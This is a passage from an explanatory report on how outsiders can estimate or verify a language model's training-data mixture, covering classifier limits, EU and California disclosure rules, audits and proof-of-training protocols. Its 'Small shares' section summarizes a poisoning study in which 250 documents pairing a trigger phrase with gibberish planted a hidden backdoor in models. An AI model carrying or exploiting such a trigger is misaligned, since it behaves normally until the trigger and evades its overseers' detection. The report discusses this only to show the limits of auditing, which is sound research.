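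*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested whether shrinking the weight change made by instruction tuning would restore the variety. It had models produce random samples with stated probabilities and measured the distance from those probabilities, defined as one minus the overlap accuracy. For a Qwen2.5 model, the distance was 0.459 with the full change, 0.291 with half of it and 0.198 with none, which is the base model. Someone who has only the chat model can't use this method, because calculating the change requires the base weights, and anyone who has those can sample from the base model directly.

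Luo and colleagues suggest future work on "inverse-alignment", a way to separate the original distribution from the effects of later training. To correct the domain shares, such a method would have to estimate each domain's multiplier, but generated text reveals only the product of that multiplier and the domain's original share.

### Filtering, rewriting and synthetic text

Filtering can make text from one source look like several different datasets. Mansour and Heckel found that a classifier could tell the web datasets C4 and FineWeb apart 87.4% of the time, even though both come from Common Crawl. Two machine-learning researchers were right 63% of the time. The classifier relied partly on formatting rather than content, and its accuracy fell to 72.4% when Mansour and Heckel removed line breaks, list markers and similar formatting.

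They also had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the texts in three ways, and trained a new classifier on each version. The last column below is calculated from the accuracies. It shows how many times more texts an investigator would need to estimate the two datasets' shares equally precisely, if both shares are near 50% and the classifier makes mistakes equally often in both directions:

| Version | Accuracy | Texts needed |
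|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.4% | 1 |
| Rewritten sentence by sentence, keeping the format | 83.2% | 1.3 |
| Rewritten freely, keeping the length | 79.5% | 1.6 |
| Rewritten freely, without unnecessary formatting | 66.0% | 5.5 |

An outsider can easily generate 5.5 times as much text, but usually doesn't have a classifier trained on text rewritten in the same way. If an investigator assumes 87.4% accuracy when the real figure is 66%, the estimate for a model that produced only rewritten C4 would be (66 − 12.6)/(87.4 − 12.6), or 71% C4.

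Developers now use a lot of rewritten and synthetic text. In Olmo 3's mid-training mix, synthetic datasets make up at least 38% of the tokens, including flashcards made from Reddit posts (5.9%) and questions made from Wikipedia (3.0%). The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a mid-training corpus that includes 8.1 billion tokens of rewritten Wikipedia and 94.5 billion tokens of synthetically rewritten code. The rewritten Wikipedia has four times the sampling weight of the rewritten code.

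These datasets also make the taxonomy ambiguous. A flashcard based on a Reddit post could count as Reddit, as educational text or as the output of the model that wrote it. Two auditors could classify such text differently and report different mixtures for the same model, without either making a mistake. The text may also transmit traits of the model that wrote it, as in subliminal learning.

Even a classifier that always identifies a text's source correctly can't always tell which mixture the text came from. Mansour and Heckel describe two datasets, X and Y, that draw on the same two sources, A and B, in different proportions. Suppose X is 70% A and Y is 30% A. A text from A is more likely to come from X, so the best possible classifier assigns all of A to X and all of B to Y, and is right 70% of the time.

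If X and Y are the only candidates, an investigator can still work out their shares. Assuming a model reproduces its training data faithfully, one that produces 50% A must have learned from equal amounts of X and Y. But suppose a third dataset, Z, is half A and half B. Training on Z alone gives exactly the same distribution of text as training on equal amounts of X and Y, so no classifier can separate the two, however much text it analyses. Real web datasets share sources in this way, though their different filters usually leave some clues, so separating C4 from Common Crawl is difficult but not always impossible.

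### Small shares

A dataset can change a model's behaviour even when it is far too small for an estimator to find. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on ordinary text plus 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and otherwise behaved normally.

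The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked about equally well on both, although the shares differ by a factor of 22. The strength of the behaviour is therefore a poor guide to the share of data behind it. The number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their proportion when Souly and colleagues finetuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

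Compare the share of 0.00016% with the errors of the estimators:

| Estimate | Error | Error ÷ poisoned share |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic text, from generated text (best of three results) | 2.0 points | 12,500 |
| English domains, from the tokenizer | 1.3 points | 8,100 |
| Five languages, from the tokenizer | 0.02 points | over 100 |

An estimate near zero can't rule out a share of two or three per cent. Luo and colleagues, for example, estimated a share close to zero for the scientific papers in LLaMA-1's training data.

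More samples would help only in theory. If poisoned documents were of average length and the 13-billion-parameter model reproduced its training data perfectly, about one generated text in 620,000 would be poisoned. An investigator would need 1.9 million texts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned text. In a sample of that size, a classifier that wrongly flagged one ordinary text in a thousand would flag about 1,900 ordinary texts.

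Larger datasets may also have little effect until they make up a certain share of the training mixture. *Small Models Scout Bottleneck Order for Large-Model Data Control* (2026) cites work by Gu and colleagues in which changing the mixing ratio or the size of the model abruptly changed what the model learned. Below such a threshold, a test of the model's knowledge could give the same result for a range of shares.

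### What would help with each problem

The causes so far arise in ordinary training, but a developer who controls both a model's outputs and its tokenizer could also mislead an estimator on purpose. The table sorts the problems by whether more generated text or more access to the model would solve them. Access here includes base models, checkpoints, weights and token probabilities, but not the developer's records:

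| Problem | Remedy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting that makes datasets harder to separate | More samples | Works if the investigator also has examples rewritten in the same way |
| Repetition of a known dataset | More access | Token probabilities can be compared with those of reference models trained for different numbers of passes |
| Order of the data | More access | Checkpoints show when the output changed, though not always why |
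| Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning | More access | The base model removes the problem |
| Number of distinct texts in an unknown dataset | Neither | The investigator has no texts to test |
| Datasets that blend the same sources | Neither | Different mixtures can give exactly the same distribution of text |
| A few hundred unknown documents | Neither | Their share is far below the error of any estimator |
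| Deliberate deception | Neither | The developer also controls what access the investigator gets |

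## Checking what developers say about their training data

Laws in the European Union and California now require developers to publish summaries of their training data, but not the proportion of each type of data. A figure such as "5% code" appears only when a developer volunteers it, usually in a technical report or model card, and nobody is required to check it.

### What the law requires

Under the EU's AI Act, developers must publish a public summary of the training data for every general-purpose model released since 2 August 2025. They have until 2 August 2027 to do so for older models. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) explains the template they fill in. For text, developers choose one of three size ranges, which are divided at 1 billion and 10 trillion tokens. The top of the middle range is 10,000 times the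 bottom. The notice states that developers need not disclose "the exact mix and composition of data sources".

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since 2022. Section 3111 of the state's Civil Code lists 12 topics for a "high-level summary" (FindLaw, 2025). Conventus Law notes that the law does not define "high-level".

| | EU template | California's AB 2013 |
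|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | One of three ranges for each type of data | Number of data points, in general ranges |
| Share of each source | No | No |
| Names of datasets | Public datasets above a size threshold | Sources or owners of the datasets |
| Names of websites | The top 10% of scraped domains by size | No |
| Text written by AI models | Names of the models, if they are on the market | Whether the developer used synthetic data |
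| Penalty | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None in the law itself |

The EU requires developers to name a public dataset only if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of its type, based on its size after filtering. This measure doesn't count how often the data is repeated in training. In LLaMA-1's recipe, Wikipedia, books, arXiv and StackExchange each made up less than 2% of the data on disk, but together they supplied 13.5% of the training data once repeats are counted. A developer using the same recipe today could leave all four unnamed.

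The rule about websites is also hard to apply. Bertuzzi (2025) pointed out in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* that the template doesn't make clear whether the top 10% is taken from each type of data or from all the data combined. For licensed data, developers only have to state whether they have any and whether it is text, images, audio or video.

### What developers have published

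Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five of the summaries the EU requires by 12 January 2026, none of them from a major developer. Many more appeared in the run-up to 2 August 2026, when the EU could start imposing fines. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July.

The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a public tracker, now lists 80 summaries and 46 models that seem to need one but have none. The missing ones include summaries for gpt-oss, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The laboratory grades each summary for transparency and for usefulness:

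| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad (Pleias) | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 (DeepSeek) | D+ | D+ |

The grades measure the quality of the document. The graders can't see the training data, so a clear and complete summary could earn a high grade and still be false. Maynard makes the same complaint about the whole system in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, because nobody audits the developers' statements.

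OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra shows how little a low-graded summary can contain. The template calls for a list of the top scraped domains, but OpenAI names none and describes only kinds of site, such as patent repositories and "region-specific portals". It describes the languages as "multilingual, with strong English coverage". Source code appears in a list of content types, which doesn't show whether code made up 1% of the text or 40%.

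The Californian documents are even shorter. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in a few paragraphs, gives the amount of data as "trillions of tokens" and names no dataset. The law firm Goodwin (2026) expects other developers to model their disclosures on those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which would make short disclosures standard.

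### Enforcement and litigation

The European Commission first used its enforcement powers under the AI Act in August 2026. It demanded information from leading developers about security, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The AI Accountability Lab reports that the EU's AI Office is also investigating developers' summaries of their training data. The Commission appears to have fined no one for an inadequate summary by early December.

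xAI, the developer of Grok, sued to block AB 2013, California's training data disclosure law. It argues that the law compels speech, takes trade secrets without compensation and is too vague. Judge Jesus Bernal refused a preliminary injunction in March 2026, although *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (MLex, 2026) quotes him as seeing a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November but had not ruled by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), and the law remains in force. The same article reports that any penalties would probably come through California's general law against unfair competition.

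### The case for secrecy

Developers have a good argument for keeping the mixture secret, because a good one takes many training experiments to find and almost no effort to copy once it is published. The RedPajama project released an open reconstruction of LLaMA-1's dataset less than two months after Meta published the recipe in February 2023. xAI argues that even a partial list of sources could show rivals which data to collect. California replies that xAI has not identified any specific trade secret that it would have to publish.

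The European Commission accepted much of the developers' argument. Its notice protects "the precise manner in which providers curate the data", which includes the proportions in which they mix it. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that others could use their estimation method to copy a company's data strategy.

Privacy is a weak reason to withhold the share of each kind of text in a training set, though it is a reason to withhold the documents themselves. A list of every page would direct people to personal information and help attackers choose which websites to tamper with, but a table of six percentages would do neither. Such coarse figures would do little for authors who want developers to disclose whether they used their books. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025) reports that an OpenAI representative urged the state's legislators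 not to require that kind of disclosure.

Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that disclosing training data won't make developers accountable while their practices and reasons for choosing data stay hidden.

### Which claims an outsider can test

| Claim | Most useful evidence | Can an outsider refute it? | Can an outsider support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mostly English" | Text sampled from a base model | Yes, if it is badly wrong | Weakly |
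| "5% code" | Text sampled from a base model | Only if the true share is several times larger | Hardly at all |
| "We did not use this dataset" | Marker texts or long verbatim passages | Sometimes | No |
| "We used no pornography" | Verbatim passages, unusual tokens | Sometimes | No |
| "We used no rival's outputs" | The rival's watermark or account records | Rarely without the rival's help | No |

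**Large shares.** A developer's claim that its training data is "mostly web text" can be checked only roughly. Luo and colleagues estimated the web share of nine open models trained on mixed sources, and their largest underestimate was 19 points. An estimate under 30% would therefore be good grounds for rejecting the claim, but one just under 50% would not, because they got that result for Amber, whose true share was 68.5%.

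A claim such as "mostly English" should be easier to test than a claim about sources, because languages are easier to classify. But Luo and colleagues leave multilingual data to future work, and the gap between what a model learned and what it generates could differ for languages. Examining the tokenizer can't replace such a test, since developers may build it from other data, as Meta apparently did for LLaMA-1. No method can refute a phrase like "strong English coverage", because it fits almost any share of English.

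If a model reproduces a planted string or a long, unpredictable passage from a named dataset, that can show that the developer trained on the text. Failing to find such text shows very little, because most training text leaves no trace strong enough to extract. Even if an outsider proves that a developer used a public dataset missing from its summary, the summary may still be correct, because the dataset may have been below the EU's 3% threshold.

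Outsiders can't confirm that a kind of text is completely absent from a model's training data, because a few hundred documents are far too few for any mixture estimate to detect. They can sometimes refute a narrower claim. The gambling phrases in GPT-4o's vocabulary would refute a claim that OpenAI had kept such text out of the tokenizer's data, but not a claim that it had kept it out of the model's data. With private data, such as customers' conversations, outsiders usually have no texts to test. But a customer who had opted out of training could plant random strings in their own conversations and look for them in later models.

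Resemblance between two models isn't enough to refute a developer's denial that it trained on a rival's outputs. But the EU template now requires developers to name the marketed general-purpose models they used to generate training data. If a developer leaves out a rival's model, the AI Office could compare that omission with the rival's account records. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, along with unnamed "specialized internal and third-party models".

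### A worked audit

Suppose a developer states that 5% of a model's training data was code, but an outsider using the method of Luo and colleagues estimates 12%. If a reader initially thought there was a 10% chance that the developer's statement was false, how much should the estimate raise that probability?

The answer depends on how wrong the method usually is. These are its results for the code share of the nine open models with mixed data:

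| Model | True share | Estimate | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 13.4% | 12.9% | −0.5 |
| OLMo-2 | 2.1% | 7.1% | +5.0 |
| OLMo-3 | 7.1% | 12.4% | +5.3 |
| LLaMA-1 7B | 4.5% | 8.3% | +3.8 |
| LLaMA-1 65B | 4.5% | 6.5% | +2.0 |
| Amber-13B | 23.3% | 41.6% | +18.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 8.8% | 17.1% | +8.3 |
| Pythia-12B | 8.8% | 18.2% | +9.4 |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 8.8% | 4.2% | −4.6 |

Seven of the nine estimates are too high. The average error is +5.2 points and the standard deviation is 6.5. The calculation needs three assumptions:

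- The model is a base model, and the method works on it as it did on these nine.
- The errors follow a bell curve with this average and standard deviation, whatever the true share.
- If the statement is false, the true share is between 10% and 30%, with every value equally likely.

Bayes' rule multiplies the reader's initial odds by the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable an estimate of 12% is under each possibility. If the true share is 5%, the error is +7 points, where the bell curve has a density of 0.059. If the true share is between 10% and 30%, the error is between +2 and −18 points, and the average density over that range is 0.016. The ratio is 0.016/0.059, or 0.26. The initial odds of 1 to 9 become 0.26 to 9, so the probability that the true share is between 10% and 30% is about 3%.

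The estimate of 12% should therefore make the reader *more* confident in the developer. The method usually overstates code by about five points, so it would typically return about 10% for a model whose training data was 5% code, and about 25% for one whose data was 20% code. The 12% estimate fits the developer's figure better than it fits most alternatives.

Someone who considered only sampling error would reach the opposite conclusion. If the true share is 5%, an estimate from 300 generated texts has a standard error of 1.3 points. An estimate of 12% is therefore more than five standard errors too high, which looks like overwhelming evidence against the developer's claim.

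The result does not depend much on the shape of the errors. If they are proportional to the true share instead of constant, the reader's belief falls to about 5%. Choosing the single alternative share that best fits the estimate would raise that belief to at most 13%. Under the original assumptions, the reader would need an estimate of about 25% for their belief to rise from 10% to 50%.

It is less robust to the choice of models. The four models with less than 8% code have errors between +2.0 and +5.3 points, a much narrower range. If these four are the right comparison, a reader who would consider the developer's statement false at a true share of 8% should raise their probability that the share is 8% instead of 5% from 10% to about 45%. But two of the four share a recipe and the other two come from the same developer, so they are weak evidence for such a narrow range. Even the nine models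 are not independent, because three were trained on the Pile.

Most outsiders would be testing a chat model, and Luo and colleagues measured no errors on chat models. Chat training could push the share of code in the output either way. Coding assistants get a lot of practice at writing code, while a model trained mainly on conversation might write less of it. Here is the same calculation with different guesses about that effect:

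| Assumed effect of chat training on the estimate | Belief that the statement is false |
|---|---|
| None | 3% |
| Doubles the standard deviation of the error | 6% |
| Adds 10 points | 0.4% |
| Removes 10 points | 28% |
| Adds or removes 10 points, with equal chances | 11% |

The reader learns almost nothing from the estimate if the direction of its error is unknown. The estimate becomes useful again only if someone measures the method's error on chat models with known training mixtures.

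### Screening and proof

An estimate too weak to show that one developer's claim is false can still help an auditor decide which models to inspect. Suppose 100 developers each claim 5% code, 10 of the claims are false, and the estimates have the same errors as in the worked audit. An auditor with time to inspect 20 models could choose those with the highest estimated shares of code, all above about 17%. On average, these would include 8 of the 10 false claims, compared with 2 if the auditor chose 20 models at random.

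The other 12 models on that list would have honest developers. That is acceptable if the next step is a request for records, but fining everyone on the list would punish more innocent developers than guilty ones. A civil court in the United States normally asks whether a claim is more likely true than not, and this evidence would not meet even that standard. Judges there also consider a technique's known error rate. No error rate is known for chat models, and an outsider can rarely establish the false positive rate for named texts.

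No regulator, court or auditor appears to have relied on an estimated training mixture. The AI Office has little need to, because it can demand information from the developer. According to the European Commission, the AI Office may verify that a developer filled in the template correctly, but it will not check whether particular works were in the data.

Courts have relied on other evidence of training. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a German music rights society, after ChatGPT had reproduced song lyrics. The court reasoned that the lyrics were too long and complex to have been reproduced by chance, which is also the reason for treating verbatim extraction as evidence of training. In the lawsuit that Anthropic settled with book authors for $1.5 billion in 2025, the important evidence was the company's own records of downloading pirated books.

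### What a developer's cooperation adds

If a developer opens its records, an inspector can work out each category's share of the training data by counting. The inspector needs a log of what the model processed, including repeats, and an agreed set of categories. Confidentiality agreements allow this without making the records public. In *The New York Times v. OpenAI*, the newspaper's experts searched training data on computers that OpenAI controlled. The search was slow, and by November 2024 the publishers had reported spending more than 150 hours on it. They also lost some of their results in an incident for which each side blamed the other.

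Inspection leaves one large gap, since the inspector has to trust that the records belong to the model on sale. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud addressed this in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). They introduced the idea of a proof of training data, a protocol by which a developer convinces a verifier that certain data produced certain weights. Their version works roughly like this:

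1. The developer saves checkpoints during training and records which data came between them. It also commits in advance to the random seed that sets the order of the data, so that it can't invent a convenient order later.
2. The verifier receives the data, the training code and the checkpoints.
3. At each checkpoint, the verifier measures the loss on the data that supposedly came just before. Models briefly overfit to recent data, so this loss should be unusually low.
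4. The verifier repeats the training between a few randomly chosen checkpoints and confirms that the result nearly matches the developer's.

The third step detects data that developers listed but did not use. Undeclared additions are harder to find, because a small amount of extra text barely changes the loss on the declared text. To find them, the verifier depends on the fourth step, which works only if the verifier happens to repeat a part of the training run that used the undeclared text.

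If checkpoints divide a training run into 1,000 segments, repeating ten of them takes about 1% of the original computation. If a developer who claimed 5% code had mixed undeclared code into the whole run, any of the ten could reveal it. If the developer had put a forbidden dataset into only ten segments, ten random checks would have a 10% chance of including one of them, and a 95% chance would require repeating about a quarter of the run. The protocol is therefore much better for verifying a large share than for verifying that something is absent. Repeated training also never matches the original exactly, because processors round numbers slightly differently. The verifier must allow some difference, and a developer could hide a small change within it.

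The verifier in this protocol sees everything the developer wants to keep secret. A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof can avoid this by showing that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its inputs, but producing one for a neural network's training is very slow. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues built such a proof in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024). Anyone could check it in 130 milliseconds, but producing it took 15 minutes for every training step of an image classifier with 10 million parameters. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take almost three years, and leading language models are many thousands of times larger.

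Secure hardware takes far less computation than cryptographic proofs. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area and sign a statement of which program ran on which data. A developer could use one to count the tokens from each domain and publish only the signed totals. In *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning*, Duddu, Das and colleagues proposed a related scheme that lets a developer demonstrate a property, such as the share of women in a dataset, without showing the dataset. The verifier has to trust the chip's manufacturer, though, and researchers have repeatedly broken this kind of protection. The signed count must also be tied to the training run, or the developer could count one dataset and train on another.

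None of these methods shows where a text came from. A verifier may confirm that a model was trained on a million conversations without finding out whether people or a rival's model wrote them, or whether the developer had permission to use them. A developer could also train a private model on data it wants to hide, have that model write new text, and truthfully declare the new text as synthetic. The European Commission's template calls for a general description of the training data behind such private models where this is needed to prevent circumvention. That description is also the developer's own statement, and checking it would require a second set of records.
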